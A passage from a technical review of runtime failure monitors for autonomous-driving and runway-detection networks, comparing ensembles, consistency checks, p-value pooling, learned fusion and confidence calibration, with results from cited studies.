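Dropout caught nearly as many failures as the ensembles but with far more false alarms, and raising the number of runs to 128 did not help. The results make every method look somewhat better than it is, because Grewal and colleagues report each one at the threshold setting that worked best on these same failures. The recordings also came from earlier work, so the ensemble members were probably not the networks that had been driving. If so, their disagreement on the badly trained networks' drives may reflect the unusual view of the road from a car that is already drifting, rather than anything about the faulty network itself.

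The low computing requirements don't carry over to other tasks either. The lane-keeping network occupies 4.7 megabytes, and a modern object detector is much larger. Running five detectors takes about five times the computation of running one, and the vehicle's computers already carry a heavy load.

Ensembles miss errors that their members share. Networks trained on the same data can all learn the same wrong rule and so agree on the wrong answer. Ferreira and colleagues therefore ask for members that are independent as well as accurate. Designers can encourage independence by varying the architecture or the data.

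### Consistency checks

The remaining scores compare a prediction with something the designer knows about the world. They need more engineering for each application, and no single formula covers them, but simple versions are easy to write down.

A plausibility check compares the size of a detected object with the usual size at that place in the image. If training boxes in that part of the image have an average height *m* and a standard deviation *s*, then a box of height *h* gets the score

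implausibility = |*h* − *m*| / *s*

An object's expected height in the image, in pixels, can be calculated by multiplying the camera's focal length in pixels by the object's real height and dividing by its distance. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall and 20 metres away should be 85 pixels high, so a "pedestrian" 300 pixels high at that distance is almost certainly a mistake. This check cannot catch a false detection that has the right size and position for its label.

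A consistency check over time counts objects that disappear and return. If a tracked cyclist has a bounding box in frames 1 and 3 but not in frame 2, frame 2 is suspect. The monitor can also use the cyclist's motion to predict where the next box should be, and so flag frame 2 without waiting for frame 3. The check misses errors that persist from frame to frame, because they are consistent and get a score of zero.

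A check between sensors can count the lidar points above the road in the vehicle's path that fall outside every detected object. This takes little computation, but the vehicle needs the second sensor, and the two must be well aligned, or calibration errors will cause mismatches. Heavy rain can disturb both sensors at once. Lidar also can't confirm a purely visual judgement, such as the colour of a traffic light.

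### Missed objects

A classifier gives one answer per image, so each of its errors comes with a top probability, an energy and a feature vector. An object detector can draw many boxes in one frame, but an object it misses gets no box, so the monitor has none of these scores for it.

The confidence scores of the other boxes are hard to summarise. In the experiment by Yatbaz and colleagues, the highest score did worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.436, and averaging it over four frames lowered this to 0.423. At the threshold that had worked best on their validation data, the single-frame version caught 98% of the failures but also rejected 99% of the correct frames. The lowest score would not obviously be better, because most street scenes contain some distant, hard-to-identify object that doesn't affect the drive.

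Detectors generate many candidate boxes and discard those below a confidence cutoff, which was 0.695 for the runway detector and 0.1 in the lidar experiment. If a pedestrian's candidate box scored 0.4, the first cutoff would discard it and the second would keep it. A monitor that reads the discarded candidates could therefore detect some missed objects. But Yatbaz and colleagues point out that a missed object may leave no candidate at all, and what the monitor can still read then depends on which score it uses.

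| Score | When it can reveal a missed object |
|---|---|
| Softmax or energy of the drawn boxes | Only indirectly, if the other boxes suggest a difficult scene |
| Distance or range check on each detection | Never, since there is no detection to check |
| Distance computed on the whole frame | If the frame as a whole is unusual |
| Reconstruction error | If the image as a whole is unusual |
| Ensemble disagreement | If at least one network draws the box |
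| Consistency over time | If the detector found the object in another frame |
| Consistency between sensors | If the other sensor registers the object |
| Plausible size and position | Never, since there is no box to measure |
| Monitor trained on recorded misses | If the scene resembles those in which the detector missed objects before |

Only ensembles and checks over time or between sensors can show where the object should be. The scores in the other useful rows give a general warning about the frame, which might justify slowing down but doesn't identify what the planner should avoid.

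The boxes a detector draws carry a stronger indirect signal of missed objects than the lidar experiment suggested. In *LFA*, Keser and Knoll (2026) labelled a camera frame as a failure if the detector missed any vehicle or person in it, then trained a monitor on the detector's confidence scores alone. Across two detectors and two driving datasets, the monitor reached AUROCs between 0.701 and 0.854. This suggests that outputs can reveal misses if the monitor learns from labelled examples instead of relying on one fixed summary of the outputs. Part of the signal may be crowding, however, because a frame with more road users offers more chances to miss one, and Keser and Knoll counted misses anywhere in the image, not just in the vehicle's path.

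Their own monitor reads internal values from four layers of the detector and learns how much weight to give each layer. It reached AUROCs from 0.716 to 0.912 and ran in under a millisecond. The second layer received the most weight on the KITTI dataset and the third on the more varied BDD100K, which helps explain why nobody has found a generally best layer. In the lidar detector of Yatbaz and colleagues, the early and middle layers were the most informative.

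Distances do much worse at this task. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) tested a detector on everyday photographs and counted an image as a failure if the detector missed at least one person in it. The nearest-neighbour distance reached an AUROC of 0.543, and two other methods that compare internal values with those from training images reached 0.533 and 0.525, all close to guessing. The detector missed people in these photographs for reasons that have little to do with unfamiliarity. The nearest-neighbour distance rose to 0.689 on drawings, paintings, bad-weather scenes and other unusual images, where unfamiliarity and failure occur together more often. It reached 0.617 in the lidar experiment.

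Zimmermann and colleagues did far better by bringing in a second network, DINO, which had learned general visual features from images without labels. Their monitor converts the detector's internal values and DINO's description of the image into two vectors of 64 numbers each, *u* and *v*, and measures the angle between them:

mismatch = 1 − (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

Training on labelled examples makes the two vectors point in the same direction when the detector has found everyone and in different directions when it has missed someone. The monitor reached an AUROC of 0.929 on the everyday photographs. When its false alarm rate was about 5%, the detector had found 84.5% of the people in the images that the monitor accepted, compared with 64.3% of the people in all images.

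The comparison with the distance-based methods is not quite fair, because they used no labelled failures. A monitor trained on the same labels but using only DINO's features raised the figure from 64.3% to 69.1%. One that used both networks' features and replaced the angle with an ordinary small classifier reached 83.7%. So most of the gain comes from combining labelled failures with both sets of features, and the angle adds little.

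In images of rain, snow and fog, the monitor helped much less, raising the share of people found from 66.1% to 71.4%. It also has to run DINO, a network with 86 million parameters, on every image it checks. Zimmermann and colleagues expect this to cause a significant delay but did not measure it. They suggest checking only every few frames, which would leave the frames in between unmonitored.

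## Rules for combining several scores

A monitor that uses several scores still has to make one decision about each prediction. The designer can compare each score with its own threshold and combine the yes-or-no results, pool the scores into a single number, train a classifier on them, or use one score to correct another. How well each method works depends on how often the scores are wrong on the same predictions.

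### OR, AND and voting

An OR rule rejects a prediction if any score crosses its threshold, and an AND rule rejects it only if every score does. A voting rule rejects it if at least *k* of the *n* scores do.

The monitor in the earlier example rejected 60% of 200 failures and 5% of 9,800 correct predictions. Suppose the designer adds a second, independent monitor with the same rates. Because it is independent, it rejects 60% of the failures the first monitor caught and 60% of those it missed. It also rejects 5% of the correct predictions, both among those the first monitor rejected and among those it accepted.

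With OR, the pair misses a failure only if both monitors miss it, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The pair therefore catches 84% of the failures, or 168. Both monitors accept a correct prediction with a probability of 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so the pair raises about 956 false alarms. With AND, the pair catches 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the failures, or 72, and rejects 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the correct predictions, or about 25. The same calculation works for three monitors.

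| Rule | Failures caught (of 200) | False alarms (of 9,800) | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 120 | 490 | 20% |
| Either of two (OR) | 168 | 956 | 15% |
| Both of two (AND) | 72 | 25 | 75% |
| Any of three | 187 | 1,398 | 12% |
| Two of three | 130 | 71 | 65% |
| All three | 43 | 1 | 97% |

If the monitors' errors are independent, requiring two votes out of three catches more failures than one monitor does, with a seventh of the false alarms. But independence is a poor assumption on the road, where fog or glare can disturb every score at once. If half of each monitor's false alarms fall on the same 245 foggy frames, AND raises about 251 false alarms instead of 25. If 40 of the 200 failures cannot be detected from either score, while each monitor still catches 120 overall, OR catches 150 failures instead of 168.

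Dario and colleagues applied their ODD, OOD and error (OMS) monitors to the runway detector in sequence, which is in effect an OR rule. Together the monitors caught about half of the failures, nearly the sum of what each caught alone, so they overlapped little. But the availability cost rose to about 0.3, and since the detector was right on about 80% of the images, the monitors rejected nearly 38% of its correct predictions. Rejecting 38% of all images at random would have caught about 38% of the failures, compared with about half for the monitors.

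A combination rule must specify how to handle missing scores, because a missed pedestrian has no box confidence or box size. An AND rule cannot reject a frame when one of its scores is missing, but an OR rule still can if another of its scores covers the whole frame.

Designers can also write a more specific formula, in which a score counts only when it is relevant. *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, a position paper by Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, gives the example of an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. Its distance estimate has to be accurate only when it has detected an obstacle. When it has detected none, the relevant risk is that it missed one. Requiring every condition at all times would make the monitor needlessly cautious. A car's monitor could similarly reject a prediction if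 the networks in an ensemble disagree, or if lidar registers an unexplained object when it is not raining heavily.

Ruchkin and colleagues want each monitor to report a probability instead of a yes or no, and they warn against multiplying these probabilities as if the conditions were independent. A blurry sonar image can cause a false detection, a missed obstacle and a meaningless distance at once. If two conditions each hold with a probability of 90%, both hold with a probability of 81% only if they are independent. The probability of both holding is 90% if they always fail together and 80% if they never do.

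### Pooling p-values

Logical rules ignore how far a score lies from its threshold. Two scores just below their thresholds trigger no alarm under any of these rules, although together they may be good evidence of a failure. Adding the scores would use that evidence, but they are on different scales, such as an energy of −7 and a Mahalanobis distance of 900.

Converting each score to a p-value provides one. The monitor compares the current score with the scores of ordinary inputs in a calibration set:

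p-value = (1 + number of calibration inputs that score at least as high) / (1 + number of calibration inputs)

If 19 of 999 calibration frames score at least as high as the current frame, the p-value is 20/1,000 = 0.02. The designer needs only ordinary inputs to calculate it, not examples of failures. The p-value is not the probability that the prediction is wrong. Its minimum depends on the size of the calibration set, and with 99 frames that minimum is 0.01.

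Statisticians have several rules for pooling *k* p-values at a chosen false alarm rate α:

- **Fisher** adds up logarithms, X = −2 × (ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*_k), and compares X with a chi-squared distribution with 2*k* degrees of freedom. For two scores with the product *q* = *p*₁ × *p*₂, the pooled p-value is *q* × (1 − ln *q*).
- **Stouffer** converts each p-value to *z*, the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normal variable exceeds with that probability. It then adds the *z* values and divides by √*k*.
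- **Bonferroni** rejects if the smallest p-value is at most α/*k*.
- **Benjamini-Hochberg** sorts the p-values and rejects if the smallest is at most α/*k*, or the second smallest at most 2α/*k*, and so on up to the largest, which has to be at most α.

Bonferroni is therefore an OR rule with stricter thresholds. The table gives the pooled p-value for each of three pairs of scores. A monitor with α = 5% raises an alarm if that pair's pooled p-value is 0.05 or less.

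| The two p-values | Fisher | Stouffer | Bonferroni | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 and 0.08 | **0.039** | **0.023** | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 0.02 and 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.29 | **0.04** | **0.04** |
| 0.04 and 0.04 | **0.012** | **0.007** | 0.08 | **0.04** |

Fisher's and Stouffer's methods raise an alarm when two scores are mildly suspicious, but Bonferroni's does not. When one score is very suspicious and the other is reassuring, only Bonferroni's method raises an alarm. The Benjamini-Hochberg method behaves like Bonferroni's except when several p-values are fairly small.

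The choice of rule depends on how failures affect the scores. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with two independent, normally distributed scores, each with a standard deviation of 1. If an unusual input raises both scores by 1 on average, a test on their sum detects 41% of such inputs at a false alarm rate of about 5%, and a Bonferroni test detects 31%. If the input instead raises one score by 1 and lowers the other by 1 on average, the average sum doesn't change. The test on the sum then detects only 5% of such inputs, the same as its false alarm rate, while the Bonferroni test detects 17%.

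A missed pedestrian may well make only one score suspicious. For example, lidar may register an object that has no bounding box while the image looks ordinary and the networks agree. Magesh and colleagues point out that a large p-value is not evidence that an input is ordinary, but Stouffer's method in particular lets a large p-value offset a small one.

### When the scores are not independent

Fisher's and Stouffer's methods both assume that the p-values of an ordinary input are independent, but scores from the same network and the same image seldom are. In the extreme case of two identical scores, pooling counts the same evidence twice. Fisher's method at a nominal 5% then raises an alarm whenever the shared p-value is below 0.093, so its actual false alarm rate is about 9.3%, or about 914 false alarms instead of 490 in the running example. With ten identical scores, Fisher's rate is about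 21%. With two, Stouffer's rate is 12.2%, Benjamini-Hochberg stays at 5%, and Bonferroni drops to 2.5%, which leaves half of the permitted false alarm rate unused.

Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues (2024), in *Combine and Conquer*, use a correction by the statistician Morton Brown. It takes the mean *m* and variance *v* of Fisher's X for ordinary inputs and compares X with a rescaled chi-squared distribution:

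scale = *v* / (2*m*), degrees of freedom = 2*m*² / *v*

Two independent scores have *m* = 4 and *v* = 8, which gives a scale of 1 and 4 degrees of freedom, as in the original method. With two copies of the same score, *m* is still 4 but *v* is 16, so the scale is 2 and there are 2 degrees of freedom. This raises the threshold on X from 9.49 to 11.98 and returns the false alarm rate to 5%. The correction doesn't change how X ranks the inputs, so the AUROC stays the same.

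Benjamini-Hochberg has a correction that makes it valid under any dependence between the scores. It divides every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*k*, which is 1.5 for two scores and about 3 for eleven. The lower thresholds make it harder to detect a problem when only one score is suspicious. With two scores and α = 5%, the p-value of a single suspicious score must be below 0.017, so the pair 0.02 and 0.90 no longer causes an alarm. Bonferroni is valid under any dependence without a correction and still raises an alarm for this pair.

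Another option is the harmonic mean of the p-values, *k* / (1/*p*₁ + … + 1/*p*_k), which equals the shared p-value when the scores are identical. In *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests*, Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues (2022) mainly use Fisher's method to combine two scores from networks that learn how probable an image is. They also consider the harmonic mean, which they say usually works best when scores are dependent.

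A simpler method is to compute the pooled score on a second set of ordinary inputs and set the threshold that gives the desired false alarm rate. This works however the scores depend on each other, but it corrects only the false alarm rate. The designer needs labelled failures to check whether the scores also miss the same failures.

Accounting for the dependence between scores in the pooled score itself can worsen detection. Reehorst and Schniter (2025), in *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection*, tried this using correlations measured on ordinary images. With small photographs from CIFAR-10 as the ordinary images, the average AUROC fell from 0.968 to 0.931. They had no information about how the scores vary together on unfamiliar images.

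### Pooling on image benchmarks

The main tests of p-value pooling use image-classification benchmarks rather than driving data. They measure how well a monitor detects unfamiliar images, not how well it detects the model's errors.

Magesh and colleagues pooled up to eleven scores with the corrected form of Benjamini-Hochberg. The scores were energy, Mahalanobis distances at several layers, and a similar set based on correlations between the features in each layer. They tested two networks on four kinds of unfamiliar image, using CIFAR-10 as the ordinary images and a false alarm rate of 10%. Energy alone detected between 42% and 97% of the unfamiliar images, depending on the network and the kind of image. Mahalanobis distance at a single layer detected between 83% and 93%, and the pooled scores detected between 95% and 98%.

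Part of that gain comes from using more layers rather than combining different kinds of score. In one test, Mahalanobis distance detected 85% of unfamiliar images at the second-to-last layer and 97% when pooled over five layers. Adding the other six scores left the detection rate at 97%.

They also tested a vote, which rejected an image if at least half of the scores crossed their thresholds. Using house numbers from the SVHN dataset as a second set of ordinary images gave 16 combinations of network, ordinary images and unfamiliar images. The vote did worse than pooling in all of them, with detection rates of 77% to 97%, against 95% to 100% for pooling. This is probably because only a few scores respond to each kind of unfamiliar image, so fewer than half may cross their thresholds. For example, the distance at the fourth layer was useful for recognising house numbers as unfamiliar, while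 distances at other layers were useful for indoor scenes and everyday objects.

Magesh and colleagues did not compare their method with Fisher's, but Dadalto and colleagues did, using 14 scores, the large ImageNet dataset and eight sets of unfamiliar images. Reehorst and Schniter pooled 24 scores, most from networks trained to recognise altered copies of the same image. The table gives the average AUROC from the ImageNet test and average detection rates from three of Reehorst and Schniter's tests. They set each rule's threshold to give the same measured false alarm rate, so dependence between the scores doesn't distort the comparison.

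| Rule | ImageNet, AUROC | CIFAR-10, 5% false alarms | SVHN, 5% false alarms | One CIFAR-10 class left out, 25% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher | 0.898 | 86.2% | 97.8% | 73.3% |
| Stouffer | 0.896 | 86.3% | 97.6% | 73.7% |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 0.892 | 80.1% | 95.2% | 74.3% |
| Bonferroni | 0.885 | 79.2% | 94.9% | 73.3% |

Fisher and Stouffer lead when the unfamiliar images come from another dataset, where many scores probably rise a little at once. They lose that lead in the harder test, where the networks have trained on nine classes of a dataset and the unfamiliar images come from the tenth. Reehorst and Schniter propose a rule that roughly adds up the squares of the suspicious *z* values, so reassuring scores do very little to offset suspicious ones. It matched Fisher in the two easier tests and reached 75.2% in the harder one.

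On ImageNet, the best single score had an average AUROC of 0.884, slightly below the 0.898 of Fisher's method. Standardising the 14 scores and taking their mean gave 0.893, so the choice of pooling rule matters less than the complexity of Fisher's method might suggest. Individual scores beat Fisher's method on four of the eight sets of images, but three different scores were needed to cover those four. Pooling is therefore mainly useful to a designer who doesn't know which kind of unfamiliar image the model will encounter.

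Adding scores can also reduce detection. In the test with a missing class, Reehorst and Schniter's rule detected 80.3% of the unfamiliar images with four closely related scores, but 75.2% with all 24, because the other 20 were much worse and weakened the effect of the four. When the unfamiliar images were house numbers, however, adding the same 20 scores raised detection from 92.7% to 99.3%.

Dropping the weakest scores does not reliably help either, because a weak score can respond to images that the others miss. Dadalto and colleagues searched all subsets of their 14 scores, and the best combination of four reached an average AUROC of 0.914, although one of the four had the second-lowest AUROC of the 14 on its own. However, they used the test images to find this subset, and a designer won't have such images for failures that haven't happened yet.

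### Learned fusion

If the designer has labelled failures, a classifier can learn how to combine the scores. Logistic regression is the simplest version:

probability of failure = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*b* + *w*₁*s*₁ + … + *w*_n*s*_n)))

Training chooses the constant *b* and a weight *w* for each score *s* so that the probabilities best fit the labels. Duplicate scores are no longer a problem because they split one weight between them, and a useless score gets a weight near zero. A decision tree or small neural network can also learn conditions, for example that disagreement between sensors means little in heavy rain. Stacking means training a classifier on the outputs of other models or monitors. Advani and colleagues stacked monitors in their audit of a lane-map model, and EvoEye also uses several signals to predict simulated collisions.

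The classifier's weak point is its labels. At ten frames per second, the 200 failures in the running example could come from only ten incidents of two seconds each. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a random split would put almost the same frame in both the training and the test data, making the classifier look better than it is. The designer therefore has to split the data by whole drives.

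A classifier also learns only from the failures in its labelled data. Dadalto and colleagues avoid learned fusion for this reason, since nobody has a representative set of the unfamiliar inputs a model will encounter. If every labelled failure happened at night, the classifier may rely mostly on brightness and ignore the lidar check that would reveal a missed pedestrian at noon. Pooling p-values avoids this shortcut because it doesn't use labelled failures, but that also means it can't identify which scores matter.

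Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, trained several classifiers to predict when an object detector would miss something on street images from BDD100K. The inputs were the weather, the type of road, the time of day and simple image properties such as brightness, contrast and blur, rather than scores from the detector. They also built a monitor from human-readable fuzzy rules. An ordinary rule might reject a frame if the image is dark and the scene is a city street. In a fuzzy rule, an image can be dark to a degree, say 0.7, and the rule applies more strongly the closer the frame is to a typical example. Training produced ten groups of conditions, each with an example image and a rule. Two groups predicted unreliable detection: dark images of city streets on clear nights, and city streets under an overcast sky by day.

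| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.202 | 0.194 | 0.236 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.185 | 0.290 | 0.208 |
| Decision tree | 0.193 | 0.221 | 0.206 |
| Neural network | 0.033 | 0.442 | 0.050 |
| Fuzzy rules | 0.018 | 0.397 | 0.014 |

These figures don't support the abstract's claim that the fuzzy monitor increases safety more than other monitors. Its availability cost is low because it rarely rejects anything, and its safety gain is less than a tenth of the random monitor's. In a separate test on missed cars directly ahead, it caught none. The comparison is also rough, because safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the detector's failure rate in every row, but their sum varies from 0.40 to 0.47.

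The other classifiers were hardly better than chance, so the problem is probably more in the inputs than in the fuzzy rules. Weather and brightness are weak predictors of whether the detector has missed a particular object. Fuzzy rules can also take model scores as inputs, for example to reject a frame if disagreement is high and the image is dark. A safety engineer can check a handful of such rules much more easily than a neural network's weights.

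### Letting one score correct another

The rules so far treat the scores as separate pieces of evidence. A designer can instead use one score to determine how much to trust another. For instance, if an image looks unlike the training data, the monitor can reduce the network's confidence score before comparing it with a threshold.

Mao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction*, tested this on a DonkeyCar, a small self-driving model car, on an indoor track about 20 metres long. One network used a camera image to predict the probability that the car would still be close to the middle of the track up to 50 frames later. An overhead camera provided the correct labels for training and testing.

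Two anomaly scores adjusted this probability. The image score was the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, averaged over the last 100 frames. The motion score was a Mahalanobis distance computed from 12 numbers that measured, among other things, how jerkily the car steered, how closely the view followed the steering, and how uncertain a second network was about what would happen next. Mao and colleagues scaled both scores to range from 0 for ordinary driving to 1 for strong anomalies.

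The adjustment works on the logit of the probability *p*, which is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and divides it by a number called the temperature:

temperature = *T*₀ × exp(*w*₁ × image score + *w*₂ × motion score)

adjusted logit = logit / temperature

A predicted probability of 0.95 has a logit of 2.94. If the anomaly scores raise the temperature from 1 to 2, the logit halves to 1.47 and the probability falls to 0.81. A monitor with a minimum of 0.90 would then reject the prediction. Raising the temperature moves the probability towards 0.5 but never past it, so a monitor with its threshold at exactly 0.5 would make the same decisions as before. It also raises low probabilities, so a 5% chance of staying on the track becomes 19%. A designer who wants anomalies to make the car more cautious has to treat that case separately.

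Mao and colleagues fitted the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ on ordinary drives and on drives artificially altered with, for example, fog, frost, pixelation and mismatched steering commands. They then tested on 22,253 frames from real drives with different kinds of problems: darkness, blur, disturbed steering and throttle commands, and delayed or frozen images. The network averaged its predictions over the original image and eight slightly altered copies.

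They measured calibration error, the average gap between the predicted probability and how often the prediction came true.

| Method | Average calibration error |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.274 |
| One fixed temperature | 0.218 |
| Temperature set by nearest-neighbour distance | 0.184 |
| Averaging over altered copies | 0.162 |
| Averaging and motion score | 0.148 |
| Averaging and image score | 0.116 |
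| Averaging and both scores | 0.116 |

The full method reduced the error by 37% compared with the best existing method, from 0.184 to 0.116. The image score achieved this reduction without the motion score, and the two versions did not differ significantly (p = 0.66). Mao and colleagues had expected the motion score to help with steering faults and delays, where single images look normal at first. But a car with faulty steering soon leaves its usual line, which makes the camera's view unusual too, so the image score also detected most of the motion faults.

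The motion score slightly improved the detection of disturbed steering and throttle commands, raising the AUROC from 0.813 to 0.843. However, the full method added 345 milliseconds per prediction when the computer processed each one from scratch. Estimating the second network's uncertainty, which only the motion score uses, took about 80% of that time. Updating the anomaly scores every ten frames would reduce the average added time to about 33 milliseconds per frame.

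The redundancy may not hold for a full-sized car. A steering fault on a 20-metre track with sharp turns changes the view almost at once, but on a straight motorway it could take longer to show in the image, so the motion score would have time to reveal it first. The car also never acted on the adjusted probabilities, and Mao and colleagues did not report how many failures a monitor using them would catch. In darkness, the network's average AUROC for distinguishing safe from unsafe moments fell from 0.944 to 0.676. Lowering the network's confidence alerts the rest of the system to this decline but doesn't make the network better at distinguishing them.

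## Whether several scores detect more failures than one

Using several scores is worthwhile if every score misses some failures, different scores miss different failures, and the vehicle can tolerate the extra false alarms. Earlier results strongly support the first condition, since no score caught every failure without also rejecting many correct predictions. The other two depend on which scores a designer combines, and meeting one makes the other harder to meet, because scores that react to different things tend to catch different failures but also raise different false alarms.

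Any monitor catches more failures if it rejects more predictions. A combination of scores therefore has to catch more failures than a simpler alternative, such as one score with a lower threshold or a monitor that rejects the same number of predictions at random.

### Three monitors on a runway detector

The runway experiment by Dario and colleagues is a useful test because its three monitors use very different inputs. The ODD monitor uses the aircraft's position and angles, the image monitor uses four simple image properties, and the error monitor uses the detector's logits. The 2,212 test images show 79 runways, none of which appear in the training data.

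Without a monitor, the residual hazard is 0.202. The combinations below use an OR rule.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 22% |
| Image | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 21% |
| Error | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 38% |
| ODD and image | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 21% |
| ODD and error | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 27% |
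| Image and error | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 26% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 24% |

Together, the three monitors cut the residual hazard nearly in half, to 0.105. They catch 48% of the failures and would catch about 51% if they were independent, so their detections overlap only slightly more than expected by chance. This supports the second premise.

In the last column, however, the ODD and image monitors do barely better than a monitor that rejects images at random, which would be right about 20% of the time because the detector is wrong on 20% of all images. The two monitors catch different failures partly because their rejections are close to random, and two random samples contain different images. Only the error monitor is clearly selective. Its safety gain is 0.040, while rejecting the same number of images at random would give 0.021.

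The image monitor adds almost nothing once the other two are in place. Those two accept 72.3% of the images, and the detector is wrong on 17.6% of the images they accept. Adding the image monitor rejects a further 13.1% of all images, but the detector is also wrong on 17.6% of those, so rejecting as many at random would have worked equally well. All three monitors together have a safety gain of only 0.097, compared with 0.082 for rejecting the same number of images at random.

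The ODD monitor isn't meant to predict errors, and a designer may need it anyway, so these figures are a little unfair to it. But its alarms are a poor indication of whether the detector is wrong, and the combined availability cost of 0.311 is nearly five times that of the error monitor alone. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use. They did not test whether an error monitor with ranges narrow enough to reject as many images as all three monitors do would have caught more failures.

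Their second experiment reverses the ranking. They altered the same images with excess brightness, two kinds of blur, fog or noise, each at three strengths. The ODD monitor can't detect these changes because the aircraft's recorded position stays the same. The image monitor now provides most of the safety gain, and the error monitor adds little. In six of the 15 settings, the error monitor adds nothing because the image monitor has already rejected almost every image. In the heaviest fog, adding the error monitor raises the safety gain from 0.281 to 0.284.

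The error monitor adds more when the corruption is harder to detect from the four image properties. Under medium-strength frosted-glass blur, the detector is wrong on 38.6% of the images. The image and error monitors have safety gains of 0.060 and 0.062 alone and 0.112 together, so they again catch mostly different failures. But together they reject 33% of the images and catch 29% of the failures, slightly worse than rejecting images at random.

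The two experiments support keeping both monitors, because a vehicle may have to handle both ordinary scenes and a defective camera. They don't show that combining the monitors picks out errors better within either setting. On badly corrupted images, the image monitor mainly turns the detector off.

### Adding internal values to outputs

In their audit, Advani and colleagues found that monitors using a driving model's outputs beat monitors using its internal values, with AUROCs of 0.825 against 0.780 for LaneSegNet and 0.924 against 0.868 for VAD. They also tested the two kinds together, because a weaker score can still improve a stronger one if it catches different failures. For LaneSegNet, giving all the numbers to a single classifier lowered the AUROC by 0.0135. Stacking the two finished monitors instead raised the AUROC by 0.0069, with a 95% interval from −0.0021 to 0.0151, so there may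 be no gain at all, and a gain much above 0.015 is unlikely.

The practical effect was just as small. When the output monitor rejected the most suspicious 20% of frames, 32.86% of the remaining frames were failures, compared with 32.78% for the stacked monitor. For VAD, adding internal values to the other monitor lowered the AUROC from 0.924 to 0.917, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

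A likely explanation is that the network computes its outputs from its internal values, so the outputs already contain much of the same information in a form that is easier to learn from. In the LaneSegNet test, the internal values also added 576 inputs to a classifier that had 167, while the number of labelled failures it could learn from stayed the same.

In the VAD test, the output monitor reads the same planned path that the failure label judges, which may make the test partly circular. Advani and colleagues repeated the test with labels that depend on information the output monitor doesn't have access to. One label marked planned paths that touched the edge of the road where the human's path did not. Outputs and motion scored 0.818, internal values 0.780, and everything together 0.802. Another label marked paths that passed within a metre of another road user, and there outputs scored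 0.703 and internal values 0.705. Internal values still added nothing measurable, although the monitors were much weaker on these labels.

One result in the same audit strongly supports combining scores. The figures below count a collision or a path error above 2 metres as a failure.

| What the monitor reads | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Vehicle's motion and driving command | 0.753 |
| Planned path and driving command | 0.815 |
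| Internal planning values | 0.844 |
| Motion, planned path and command | 0.900 |
| All of these | 0.890 |

Motion and the planned path each detect failures less well than the internal values, but together they detect them much better. This makes sense because a planned path can be reasonable at one speed and implausible at another, which neither source reveals alone. If Advani and colleagues had compared only one of the two with the internal values, they would have reached the opposite conclusion about whether a monitor needs the internal values.

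The audit covers two models and fairly simple classifiers, so it doesn't rule out gains from internal values elsewhere. Zimmermann and colleagues gained a lot by combining a detector's internal values with those of DINO, but DINO is a separate network with different training. A new score seems more likely to help if it comes from a different source than if it comes from the same computation as the existing scores.

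### Reading a whole driving system

Cheng and colleagues' EvoEye system includes a monitor called FusionMonitor, which runs alongside Apollo, Baidu's driving software. It reads four kinds of messages from Apollo's modules: detected obstacles, their predicted movements, the planned path, and the control commands for steering, throttle and brake. A small network condenses each message and combines the four results for each of the last five frames, which cover a quarter of a second. From these it estimates the risk of a collision in the next three seconds. Each estimate takes 2.5 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

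Cheng and colleagues tested FusionMonitor in the CARLA simulator, with other cars cutting in on a highway and crossing at an unprotected intersection. They compared it with two rule-based methods and one learned monitor. The first rule-based method, time to collision, estimates how soon two vehicles would collide if neither changed speed or direction. The second, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, checks distances and speeds against formal rules for safe driving. The learned monitor is an autoencoder that takes the same module messages as input as FusionMonitor but trains only on frames without an upcoming collision.

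The table shows the share of pre-collision frames that each monitor flagged, with thresholds set to give a 5% false alarm rate on separate validation data.

| Monitor | Highway | Intersection |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 0% | 35.0% |
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | 0% | 2.0% |
| Autoencoder | 11.1% | 23.4% |
| FusionMonitor | 48.9% | 64.8% |

FusionMonitor warned before all 25 highway collisions, a median of 4.2 seconds ahead, and before 98 of the 99 collisions at the intersection, a median of 2.8 seconds ahead. At the intersection, the time-to-collision measure warned of every crash but only 1.1 seconds ahead, while the autoencoder warned 3.7 seconds ahead but missed 17 crashes.

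These improvements are large, but using input from four modules explains only part of them. The autoencoder uses input from the same four modules and does far worse, so much of FusionMonitor's lead over it must come from other parts of the design, probably mainly from training on labelled collisions. Cheng and colleagues isolated the effect of the inputs by training versions of FusionMonitor with less input.

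| Version of FusionMonitor | AUROC, highway | AUROC, intersection |
|---|---|---|
| Perception only, five frames | 0.719 | 0.905 |
| Perception and prediction, five frames | 0.732 | 0.900 |
| Perception, prediction and planning, five frames | 0.742 | 0.910 |
| All four modules, one frame | 0.725 | 0.899 |
| All four modules, five frames | 0.774 | 0.918 |

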